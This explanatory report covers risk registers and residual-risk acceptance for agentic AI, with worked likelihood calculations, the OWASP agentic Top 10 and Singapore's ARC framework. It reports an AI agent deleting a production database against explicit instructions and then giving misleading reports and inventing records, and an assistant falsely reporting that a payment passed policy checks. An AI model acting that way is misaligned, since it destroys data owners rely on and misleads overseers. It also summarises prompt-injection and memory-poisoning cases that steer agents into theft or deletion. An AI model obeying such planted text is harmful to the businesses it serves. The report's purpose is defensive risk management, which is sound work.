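# Documenting known and foreseeable risks and accepting residual risk in agentic AI systems

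## What a risk record for an AI agent contains

An agentic AI system, or agent, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account, a code interpreter or a payment service. An agent can delete a database or pay the wrong supplier itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if a person acts on it. Developers of agents are therefore increasingly expected, as makers of medical devices have long been, to write down what could go wrong, what they have done about it, how much risk remains, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. They usually do this in a risk register, a regularly updated table with one row per risk.

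In a risk record, the list of actions a system can take without asking matters more than whether the system is called an agent. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats the term as colloquial and gives a working description of an agent as a system that takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define an agent's capabilities as the actions it can execute on its own with the tools and resources it has. They do so because a reviewer learns little from a list of tool names. Four different search tools do much the same job, while one connector to a code-hosting site may let an agent both read code and change it.

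A hypothetical accounts agent at a mid-sized company reads email from suppliers, matches invoices to orders, remembers past dealings, and pays the invoices. If it instead drafted payments for a clerk to send, most of its risk record would change, even though the underlying model would be identical.

### Risk, and the part that remains

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO's *Medical devices* (2000), an international standard for makers of medical equipment, has nearly the same definition and credits it to a 1999 guide for writers of safety standards. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, quotes a similar definition from the EU's 2023 regulation on product safety.

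Residual risk, the risk that remains after controls, comes from the same family of standards, as does the idea that somebody has to accept it. According to *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), structured risk analysis spread after the Second World War with aviation, aerospace and nuclear power. European directives then required it of medical-device makers but gave them little guidance on when a remaining risk was acceptable. The 2000 standard supplied the rest of the process but no numerical limit for acceptable risk. ISO requires the manufacturer to write a policy for setting the acceptable level, and then to put the resulting acceptance criteria (rules fixed in advance for judging a residual risk) into the plan for each device.

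"Combined" also leaves room for choice. When the harm is financial, people multiply probability by severity. For other harms, they tend to use a grid of probability against severity, though some harms fit neither method well. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* is a research project on this difficulty. The Act's definition suggests a quantity, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement. If an agent screens job applicants and rejects some because of their age, a low monthly rate of such rejections doesn't settle whether they are acceptable.

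### One line of the register

The entries below are invented, but their fields follow a safety engineer's order: identifying hazards, reducing the risk, verifying the reduction, and documenting acceptance. The steps of the American military's system-safety standard follow the same order, according to slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA).

| Field | Entry for the accounts agent |
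|---|---|
| Hazard | Permission to pay suppliers without a clerk |
| Event | Text planted in an invoice causes the agent to pay an attacker's account |
| Harm | The company loses the money and the real supplier goes unpaid |
| Likelihood before the control | 5 diverted payments a month |
| Severity | About $4,000 per payment |
| Control | A clerk must approve any payment to a new bank account |
| Evidence that the control works | 4 diverted payments in 800 staged attacks |
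| Residual risk | 0.5 diverted payments a month, about $24,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Acceptance decision | Finance director accepts the risk until 30 June |
| Review trigger | A real diverted payment, a new tool or model, or more than 10,000 tasks a month |

The planted text is a prompt injection, meaning words placed in material an agent reads that cause it to follow an outsider's instructions. Many registers would list only "prompt injection" in the risk column, which isn't enough to work with. NIST, the US standards institute, uses floods to illustrate the problem in its December 2025 guidance on cybersecurity registers. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse. Analysts need a specific scenario, such as a hurricane that causes a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages the file servers and costs the business revenue. That chain has three links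 (hazard, event and harm), and a control can break it at any of them.

(The words do shift between authors. A hazard in the product-safety tradition is a possible source of harm, here the permission to pay. Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the impact at the far end, so a reader who moves between registers should check which end of the chain the column describes.)

Every likelihood in the record needs the same unit of time. NIST recommends this so that an organisation can compare and merge its registers; an entry of "5 a month" can't be combined with one of "unlikely". Each likelihood also needs the assumptions behind it. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations deploying agents, the assessor rates likelihood and consequence under stated assumptions and records the remaining uncertainty next to the treatment. For the accounts agent, the main assumption is the volume of work,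 which is why volume is also a review trigger.

The evidence field is the one most likely to be thin, because listing a control (a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe) is easier than showing that it works. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that practitioners in established industries know the limits of their controls from long operating experience, whereas many controls for advanced AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. A template in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) has one box for the likelihood the team expects after the control, which is only a prediction, and another for the likelihood it measures once the control is running.

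Test results can also mislead when agents help with the testing. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a patch and then writes the tests that the patch passes. The results are some evidence, but the same workflow produced both the claim that the patch works and the support for it.

Risk registers often blur the roles of owner and acceptor. The owner manages the risk from week to week, while the acceptor has the authority to proceed with a stated residual risk and is named as the person who made that decision. The template in Quinn and colleagues has a box for the owner and a tick-box for "accept", but no separate box for the person who accepted the risk. US defence projects are stricter. Under a rule quoted in NDIA slides, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks, a more senior executive must accept serious ones, and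 the top acquisition official must accept high ones, in every case before the project exposes people or equipment to the hazard.

Two companies may also share one risk. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. If a software vendor supplies the accounts agent and the customer decides which bank account it draws on, the vendor cannot reliably fill in the severity field alone.

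The last field is there because an acceptance becomes outdated. AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces the US military standard, under which someone must accept the revised risk if accident reports or user feedback show that a known risk is higher or lower than previously thought. For an agent, a calendar date alone is a weak trigger for renewing acceptance, since a team can connect a new tool at any time.

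### Where the numbers come from

The accounts agent does 10,000 tasks a month. If 1% of them expose it to malicious text and 5% of those 100 attempts succeed, the agent takes 5 harmful actions a month. The approval rule cuts the success rate to 0.5%, which leaves 0.5 harmful actions a month, or 6 a year. At $4,000 each, the residual loss is $24,000 a year.

The method is a small event tree with a yes-or-no question at each step. Multiplying together the probabilities along a branch and the loss at its end gives the exposure for that branch. Quinn and colleagues work through a larger tree, in which malicious code has to pass several layers of defence before it can steal data. The probability that all the layers fail is a little under 15%, and the loss would be $1.4 million, so the exposure is about $205,000.

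The company can count its 10,000 tasks, but the other two inputs are uncertain. The 1% depends on what attackers choose to do next month. The 0.5% comes from 4 successes in 800 staged attacks, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14% to 1.3%, so the "6 a year" in the register could be anywhere from about 2 to 15. Even that range assumes that real thieves write attacks like the ones the testers wrote. Multiplying also gives the same total for six thefts of $4,000 as for one theft of $24,000, though a finance director may well accept one and refuse the other.

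Volume is the other thing that intuition handles badly. Say the agent has a second fault: once in 10,000 runs it pays an invoice twice. If p is the chance of failure on one run, then 1 − p is the chance that the run goes well, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that n independent runs all go well. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.0001 and n = 50,000, the probability of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or 99.3%. The accounts agent reaches 50,000 runs in five months. The probability passes 50% after about 6,900 runs, which take the agent three weeks.

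Testing can miss a rare failure because it includes too few runs. If an agent makes a double payment about once in 10,000 runs, a team that tries it 1,000 times before launch has a 90% chance of never seeing one. The team would need about 30,000 runs without a double payment to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

The word "independent" does real work in the formula. Copies of one agent share one model, so an attack that works once will probably work again the same afternoon. Dependence of that kind leaves the expected number of failures where it was, five in 50,000 runs, but the failures arrive in clumps: long quiet stretches, then several at once. A quiet quarter is weaker evidence than it looks. (Several controls on one risk raise a similar problem, since they may fail together.)

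### Known, foreseeable and unforeseen

A known risk is one that people have already seen, in testing, in use or in comparable systems. Deleting a database is a known risk for coding agents. Khoo and colleagues rate its likelihood at four out of five for a hypothetical app-building agent, and cite a 2025 case in which a coding tool from Replit wiped a customer's database.

A reasonably foreseeable risk has not yet appeared in this system, but a competent developer should anticipate it. (The AI Act has its own legal test for foreseeable misuse.) For example, a malicious email could plant a false note about a supplier's bank details in the accounts agent's memory, and the agent could act on the note six weeks later. A developer can foresee this from the list of capabilities without having seen it happen, because the agent reads email from strangers, stores information in memory and makes payments.

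Examples of unforeseen risks are better drawn from the past, because a risk that someone can describe today has become foreseeable. Van Vroonhoven recalls the iron machines of the nineteenth century, when brittle castings and pressurised steam killed people repeatedly, and the accidents revealed the need for safety principles. Records of past incidents are of limited help in identifying unforeseen risks. As Ziosi and colleagues note, AI incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention, and no database contains an event without precedent.

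A register can still help with risks nobody has identified. Ziosi and colleagues want it to state its scope, its assumptions, the method people used to look for risks, and what changed between versions. A later reader can then tell whether a missing risk was outside the scope or the team overlooked it. When choosing which controls to record, the team can also favour those that limit harm whatever the cause. For example, a daily cap on payments limits losses even from attacks nobody has thought of, which a filter trained on last year's injections may miss.

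### Why agents strain the record

By comparison, the risk register for a classifier such as a spam filter might fit on a page. The filter takes one message and returns one of two labels, so it can make two kinds of mistake. A team can measure both on a fixed set of messages, and the results hold until someone retrains the filter or the mail changes.

An agent's actions are open-ended. The accounts agent can email a supplier, split a payment, or cancel an order it decides was a duplicate, and no list of events will cover every sequence of actions. Risk registers for agents therefore tend to work better when their entries start from capabilities rather than particular outputs.

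An agent's tools and permissions change, often without any change to the model. Dykstra describes the thing under assessment as "a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context, and human oversight". If the agent's payment limit rises from $5,000 to $50,000, every test result still stands, but the severity column in the risk record is too low by a factor of ten. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many company safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and give less systematic attention to where people deploy it and what they connect it to.

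Memory makes an agent in its sixth month somewhat different from the one the team tested. It also breaks the repeated-run formula's assumption that runs are independent, since one bad memory entry can spoil every later run that reads it.

The owner field is hard to fill in when an agent acts on instructions from other agents. If the accounts agent takes an instruction from a purchasing agent, which took it from a supplier's sales agent, three organisations' records each contain part of what happened. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risk in agent products, draws on a list of risks that includes difficulty assigning responsibility for an agent's action and the chance that nobody has enough information to judge whether an agent followed its rules.

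Of these, outside content makes the likelihood column hardest to fill in. Hostile text can only make a spam filter mislabel a message, but anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to steer what it does. The likelihood depends on an opponent who adapts, so last month's rate is a poor guide to next month's.

Dykstra argues that delegating work to people comes with safeguards that software lacks, even though companies cannot inspect those people's minds. A manager can question a colleague who signs off on a change, a court or employer can sanction them, and they will usually admit when they are out of their depth. An agent's approval makes no one responsible unless somebody designs the surrounding system to assign responsibility. This seems right, so the register's acceptance field needs a person's name, even where an agent drafted every other field.

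### Register, file and public document

People use "risk documentation" to mean any of three documents, each with different readers. One is the internal register, which is for the people who run the system. It changes often and should be blunt, including names, costs and the controls that don't work yet. Some of this would help an attacker, which is a fair reason to keep the register inside the company.

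The file for regulators is meant to let an outsider check the work. ISO defines the medical-device version, the risk management file, as a set of records that need not be kept in one place, and an inspector judges compliance by reviewing it. Van Vroonhoven explains that the file must be traceable, so that a reader can start from any hazard and find its analysis, evaluation and controls, and the judgement of the risk that remained. The file's scope depends on the product's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it, so the file can't be completed if that purpose is vague.

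The public document is for customers, researchers and everyone else. For AI, it is often a system card or a risk report. A system card is a developer's account of a product's tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's argument for how large its overall risk is, taking into account all its models and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that adoption of such documentation is uneven and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

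The accounts agent's entry would differ between the register, the file and the public document. The register has the 4 failures in 800 and the finance director's name. The file adds the test protocol, the raw results and the criteria in force on the day of the decision. The public document might have a single sentence advising customers to keep payment approval switched on. Readers couldn't tell from that sentence whether the company expects two thefts a year or fifteen.

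## The OWASP list and other catalogues of agent risks

A team starting a risk register can take many of its first entries from published catalogues. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. The most prominent one written for agents is probably the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. Copying from it is quick and makes it harder to claim later that the team missed an obvious risk. The quality of the resulting register depends a lot on which kinds of risk the catalogue was meant to identify.

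### Who wrote the OWASP list

OWASP is a non-profit community of security specialists, best known for its list of common flaws in web applications. Its generative-AI project released its list of agent risks in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports that the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. John Sotiropoulos, a security practitioner, chaired the work. The ten entries build on guidance on agent threats that the group had been publishing since February 2025. The review board included people from NIST, Britain's Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses before others do.

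The OWASP list is based on expert judgement, informed by incidents. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names a real system or exploit for six of the ten entries, but none for identity abuse, messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Those four risks may be just as real, but a team that needs to put a number on their likelihood gets less help with them.

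The examples below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck that goes through the list. The "ASI" prefix comes from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email thread causes an assistant to send the thread and its attachments to an outsider, when the user only wanted a summary |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An attacker's input leads an agent to treat valid records as "old" and delete them |
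| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, and an attacker uses that agent to make private code public |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered connector returns text that the agent takes for its next steps, and the agent deletes a code repository |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | A web page tells an agent to download and run a script, which breaks out of its isolated environment |
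| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Text planted in an assistant's long-term memory distorts its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description and intercepts instructions meant for the real one |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the agents downstream shut the network |
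| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | An assistant wrongly reports that a payment passed its policy checks, and a finance clerk approves the fraud |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A Replit coding agent deletes a production database and gives misleading reports afterwards |

OWASP organises the list mainly by attack. Typically, an outsider uses the agent's legitimate powers, causing data theft, data loss, fraud or an outage. Eight of the ten examples involve an attacker. The exceptions are the false alarm in ASI08, which can start with an honest mistake, and the Replit incident, in which nobody attacked the agent.

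The entries also overlap. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A single poisoned email could hijack an agent's goal, cause it to misuse its payment tool and leave a false note in its memory, so one theft would fall under three entries. This overlap is harmless in a list meant to raise awareness, but a team that gives each entry its own row and expected loss in a risk register will count the same loss three times.

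### Sorting by failure, cause, task or harm

Microsoft's taxonomy for agentic systems lists failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong with or without an attacker. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction has failed whether the instruction came from an attacker or a colleague. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier threat document, and that two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team sat on OWASP's review board. A risk that appears in both catalogues is therefore less strongly confirmed than if two independent teams had identified it.

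The MIT AI Risk Repository collects over 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Its compilers sort each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. They also sort the risks into seven broad areas of harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues admire the coverage but find the repository hard to use in an audit, partly because the compilers kept the wording of their sources. For example, "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" appear side by side, although the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third a root cause. Someone building a risk register would have to put them in different columns or leave one out.

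The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written an agentic profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the framework's subcategories describe activities rather than risks. A profile of it therefore starts from what an organisation should do, such as working out a system's context or monitoring it in use. This makes it a different kind of document from the OWASP list, and it is probably more useful for assigning work than for finding hazards.

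Eticas, an audit firm, sorts risks mainly by harm. Version 3 of its taxonomy, which the July 2026 paper describes, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Of the five catalogues, it comes closest to sorting by affected right, since two of its main categories are fairness and privacy. Each subcategory names a harm, and a separate field lists the mechanisms that can cause it. For example, one harm is worse outcomes for a protected group, and one of its mechanisms is a design that shuts out disabled users. Eticas splits a subcategory when assessing it would take two different test methods, and merges two subcategories when it would always test them together.

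The Eticas category for agents is an exception because it covers a kind of system rather than a kind of harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues define it as risks specific to systems that plan on their own, call outside tools, act over many steps and interact with other agents. A leak of personal data by an agent could fall under this category or under privacy. They accept such overlaps because a separate category makes agents visible to an auditor.

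### How much other frameworks cover agents

Eticas also compared its own categories with 18 laws, standards and taxonomies. For each Eticas subcategory, reviewers looked for a counterpart in each framework and labelled the match exact, close, broader, narrower or related. A summary table shows the best match among the subcategories in each category.

Five of the 18 frameworks closely or exactly match the agentic category, 2 match it more weakly and 11 do not match it. The five are the OWASP list, the Cloud Security Alliance profile, AIUC-1 (an auditable standard with controls for agents), IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and AIR 2024, a set of 314 risk types that researchers extracted from regulations and company policies. The two weaker matches are the EU AI Act and NIST's framework. By comparison, 12 frameworks closely match the fairness category, and 12 match privacy.

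Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since laws and standards take years to negotiate and agents came into use within about 18 months. They write that the frameworks with direct coverage all date from 2025 or later, but their own table slightly contradicts this by including AIR 2024 among the close matches.

The agentic category has five close matches, one more than environmental impact, so its low total is less striking than it first seems. The shortage is more notable in Eticas's compliance tier, which holds binding laws and the standards an assessor can check a company against. Seven of the 18 frameworks are in that tier, and only AIUC-1 among them closely matches the agentic category.

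Even this probably reflects vocabulary more than legal duties. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to an agent that screens job applicants as they do to any other screening tool. The scoring also errs in the other direction, by counting a whole category as a close match if one subcategory matches well. Eticas's auditors made the matches by hand, and the authors call them tentative. Their practical advice still seems sound: an audit of an agent against the AI Act or the ISO standard for AI management will be partial, so the auditor should add a source written for agents.

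### One deletion, five catalogues

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear out inactive customer accounts. The agent takes "inactive" to mean anyone who hasn't ordered this year and deletes 3,000 accounts, some belonging to customers with open warranty claims. The agent has permission to delete these records, and no attacker is involved.

On the OWASP list, this event looks like tool misuse (ASI02). Sotiropoulos's example for that entry is almost the same, except that an attacker supplies the misleading input. Vendors who explain the entry describe it more broadly, and the event clearly fits their description. *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, includes ambiguous instructions among the causes and gives the example of an authorised agent deleting valuable data. Snyk, another security company, also counts ambiguous instructions and stresses that an agent can cause the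 harm while acting entirely within its permissions.

"Rogue agents" (ASI10) is also a possible category for the example, because OWASP put the Replit deletion there. Accounts of that incident differ in a way that affects the classification. In Sotiropoulos's version, the agent made up a maintenance task and carried it out. Help Net Security says the agent deleted the database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion couldn't be undone. Neither account closely matches the agent in the example, which had a real task and misjudged its limits. ASI02 fits better, but two careful people could classify the event differently.

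A catalogue of failure modes such as Microsoft's should easily cover an agent that misreads an instruction, because the misreading is itself a failure, whether or not an attacker is involved.

Under the MIT Repository's causal scheme, the deletion could be coded as caused by an AI, unintentional and after deployment. It could also be coded as caused by a human, unintentional and before deployment, because somebody gave a customer-service agent unlimited deletion rights. Both codings are correct, but the first suggests testing how the agent reads vague requests, while the second suggests removing the permission. For areas of harm, Eticas found no match between the Repository and its agentic category but a close one for reliability, so the deletion would probably be classified among general failures of AI systems.

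If the Cloud Security Alliance profile follows NIST's framework, it has no separate entry for the erased records. Their loss would appear as tasks that nobody did, such as establishing what the agent could delete or monitoring how much it was deleting.

The event fits most exactly in the Eticas taxonomy, in the sub-group for autonomous actions and tool use. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use nearly the same example, an agent with deletion access that over-interprets an instruction, to explain why agents need a category. Other parts of the event belong elsewhere in the taxonomy. The company's ability to restore the records falls under operational resilience, a sub-group of reliability that Eticas still treats as emerging. Responsibility for the agent's permission to delete falls under accountability, which is part of governance.

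The customers' loss is harder to classify. The Eticas privacy category includes processing personal data in breach of data-protection law, which might cover an unlawful erasure. However, its sub-groups are about collecting too much data, failing to protect it, and models that reveal it, whereas these customers' warranty records were deleted. A team that worked only from these headings could document the agent's mistake thoroughly without recording that it harmed customers.

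### When the agent does what it was told

If the company's written policy instead defined an inactive customer as one without an order this year, and the agent applied that policy correctly, the same 3,000 people would still lose their records.

This case is hard to match to an OWASP entry because nobody hijacked the agent, poisoned its memory or stole its credentials, and it used its tool as its owner intended. However, Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* argues that agents "fail by behaving correctly according to their instruction" in situations the developer didn't expect, and that OWASP wrote the agentic list for such systems. That argument holds for harm an agent causes within its permissions, which ASI02 covers, but it is much less convincing when the agent was following the company's instructions, because the mistake is then in the policy.

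Eticas covers organisational failures better than the OWASP list does, since its governance category includes missing checks and unclear responsibility. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call weak governance the main cause of failure in real incidents. They base this on their experience of auditing more than fifty systems, so it may partly reflect which clients hire auditors. Their claim is still a useful corrective to the OWASP list, where most of the examples require an attacker.

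OWASP has an answer to this criticism. Its 2026 report on the state of agent security, as summarised by Help Net Security, argues that safety and security teams can no longer work separately on agents that act on live data. The Replit deletion had no attacker, but an attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions, so limiting them deals with both accidents and attacks. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains OWASP's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

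OWASP is right about the misread instruction. If the agent needs a person's approval to delete more than 50 records, the approval step works the same way whether a thief or a colleague wrote the request. But that step does little about the bad policy, because the person reviewing the deletion would check it against the policy, find that it complied, and approve it.

### Does a published entry make a risk foreseeable?

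Publication affects what a competent developer should anticipate. Since December 2025, anyone giving an agent deletion rights has been able to read for free about agents that deleted the wrong thing. OWASP's lists are also fairly well known. OWASP (2026) reports that the latest edition of its companion list, for applications built on language models, had 10,000 downloads in two days. A developer who claimed in 2026 that nobody could have expected a wrongful deletion would have a weak case.

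"Tool misuse" is so broad a category that it makes almost anything foreseeable. It covers a wrong payment, a deleted archive and an email to the wrong client, so a developer who copies the heading has foreseen all of them, but only in a very general sense. The developer needed to anticipate that this agent, with these rights, might interpret "inactive" too broadly, and no catalogue can include a risk that specific to one system.

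In a worked example from Eticas, Galdon Clavell and colleagues show that a single heading can cover very different levels of risk, which testing can distinguish. Seven of the frameworks Eticas compared include personal data leakage. The example uses published results for an early version of GPT-4, in which researchers put email addresses into the model's input and counted how often it revealed them. The rate was 0% without any prompting towards disclosure, 51% after the input included one example of the model giving an address away, and 84% after three examples. Eticas rates these results 1, 4 and 5 on its scale from 0 to 5.

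The same percentage can also get different ratings. Eticas gives its top severity rating when a model reveals 60% of the data a user typed in, but only 30% is needed for data the model memorised in training. In the second case, the person had no way of knowing that the data was exposed. Eticas describes these thresholds as a first attempt. It has gone all the way from named risk to grade only for privacy and fairness, so there is no equivalent measurement yet for an agent that deletes too much.

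A catalogue might at least show which risks are most common. OWASP moved towards this in the 2026 edition of its language-model list by checking the ranking against thousands of real security incidents. "Excessive agency", meaning more power or freedom than an application needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, who sits on the review board for OWASP's agent list, called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. That agreement is better evidence than a vote among experts, and it supports putting permissions near the top of any agent's risk register.

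But a ranking across an industry is a poor guide to one system. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents, and that coding agents produce most of the new attack data. The owner of a payroll agent can't use such a ranking to estimate how likely a risk is in that agent. A database of security incidents also leaves out harm that nobody reported as a security incident. If customers lost their records under a lawful but careless policy, they would complain to customer service, and their complaints would probably not reach the database.

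Sotiropoulos's slides go some way towards a selection. They match the ten entries to eight types of deployment, from an assistant inside a vendor's product to networks of agents at different companies. For a single agent that a company builds in-house, such as the accounts agent, they highlight seven of the ten entries. Supply chains, messages between agents and cascading failures drop out. This is a sensible first cut, though a shortlist of seven out of ten leaves most of the choosing to the team. (The EU's code of practice for the most capable models settles part of the choice by rule, with a fixed set of large-scale risks that every signatory must assess.)

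Galdon Clavell and colleagues would say that no single taxonomy should serve every purpose, because researchers need broad collections, policymakers need principles, and auditors need risks small enough to test. They also prefer admitting a gap to forcing a match. When they checked their taxonomy against NIST's 12 risk areas for generative AI, they counted seven as covered, four as partly covered and one, intellectual property, as missing. If they have no test for a mechanism within a risk, they still list it as an empty slot. A risk register could do the same by including a row for "agent misreads a bulk deletion request" and leaving the evidence column empty. This would be more honest than omitting the row, and more useful than copying one from OWASP and adding a reassuring "medium" rating.

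The choice of risks also depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and those where agents meet on open infrastructure that nobody runs. The report covers a selection of risks, not a complete catalogue, and identifies who can act on each one. If the agent that erased the 3,000 records belongs to the company, the company can remove its deletion rights the same day. If it belongs to a supplier on a shared platform, the company may need the supplier's agreement first, and should record this in its register. General lists of risks don't include such details about individual agents, which is why Singapore's method starts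 from what a particular agent can do.

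## Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework: from a list of risks to a register

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, published the first version of the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework as a website in July 2025. Khoo and colleagues published a fuller version that December. The framework is designed for an organisation with many agents and one central governance team, which couldn't keep up if every agent needed its own in-depth assessment. Instead, a developer describes the agent on a form, looks up the risks that go with that description, rates them, and adopts the controls for the risks that matter.

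### How the framework derives a risk

The description covers the agent's components (a language model, instructions, tools and memory), its design and its capabilities. Design means how agents connect to one another, who may access what, and how well people can monitor the resulting system. The capabilities come from a list of 13, which includes planning, running code, managing files, making business transactions, and sending official communications that nobody checks first.

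Every risk in the register combines one of these elements with a way of failing and a harm. An agent can fail on its own, an outsider can manipulate it, or a tool it relies on can break. The nine categories of harm range from data breaches to biased decisions. In one of the framework's examples, an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries. The element is file and data management, the agent fails on its own, and the harm is to the application and its infrastructure.

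The 4 components, 3 aspects of design and 13 capabilities total 20, which gives 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 possible combinations. Many make no sense. For example, instructions can't break down the way a tool can. The draft register has 46 entries, each supported by a real example or an academic study. Eighteen come from components and design, so they apply to agents generally. The other 28 apply only to agents with the relevant capability.

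Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short, but it leaves out foreseeable risks that haven't happened anywhere yet. A team could keep a second list of plausible combinations that no case supports yet, and review it whenever it updates the register.

### Ratings and the cut-off

Each applicable risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for impact and another for likelihood. Impact depends heavily on context. For example, an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document. Likelihood depends more on features of the failure itself, such as how easily someone can repeat an attack and how much access they need.

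The organisation then sets minimum scores for impact and likelihood. Khoo and colleagues describe a hypothetical research agent whose owner sets the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 and 5, so it stays. By their count, 38 risks apply to this agent, and the 10 that meet both minimums have 17 associated controls. For a hypothetical app-building agent, 25 of 48 risks meet the lower minimums of 3 and 3.

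These totals don't quite match the published register, which has only 46 entries, too few for a total of 48. The discussion of the research agent also cites risks numbered 53 and 54. The counts probably come from an earlier, longer draft. The mismatch doesn't undermine the method, but it is a good reason to put a version number on a register.

A more serious problem is that some scores already include the effect of a control. For the risk of a compromised language model, the research agent scores 3 for impact, which meets the minimum, but only 1 for likelihood, because it uses verified models from trusted providers. Using only such models is also the first control the register recommends for that risk. The risk therefore falls below the cut-off because of a control, and a team that records controls only for risks above the cut-off has no record of why the model's source matters. Someone looking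 for a cheaper model a year later could switch to an unvetted one. Scoring each risk both before and after controls avoids this.

### Controls and what they leave

The register attaches controls to each risk at three levels. Teams must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt Level 1, and should consider Level 2 for high-risk systems. For example, the controls for unintended deletion include the ability to restore files at Level 0 and human approval of destructive changes at Level 1.

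The levels aren't always consistent. One entry puts human approval of high-impact actions at Level 1, while another puts human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" at Level 0. Agents take almost all their consequential actions through tools, so applying the stricter level is safer.

Expectations for these controls fell during 2025. In July, GovTech described them as helping to bring each risk "to an acceptable level". By December, Khoo and colleagues expected significant residual risk even with several controls in place. They asked the organisation to evaluate the remaining risk and, if it is unacceptable, to add measures, technical or otherwise.

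The ARC framework has no scale for residual risk, no criteria for accepting it, and no rule about who accepts it. A table comparing ARC with other frameworks lists a "sign-off workflow" among its products, but the implementation steps don't specify who signs. An organisation could follow ARC fully and finish with a well-organised list of risks and controls but no record of who decided to proceed.

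The central governance team sets the scales and the cut-off, gives developers a simple form or checklist, and validates and audits what they declare. It also reviews the register on a regular schedule, as new threats and regulations appear. The audit matters because the method depends on the list of capabilities. If a developer forgets that a connector can write files as well as read them, the form will omit the risks of writing files.

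### National guidance and an international companion

ARC is open-source guidance that any organisation can use. Singapore's national guidance is a separate document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's technology and media regulator. The government launched it in January and released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents the framework as guidance and stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. The law firm Bird & Bird (2026) advises organisations to check their current and planned agents against the framework and update their policies and training to match.

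IMDA refers readers to ARC for a fuller list of controls and adds some things that ARC lacks. It counts reversibility as a factor in impact, since an agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time but can't unsend an email to someone outside the company. It also lists triggers for review, including a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, and degraded performance. A reworded prompt may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

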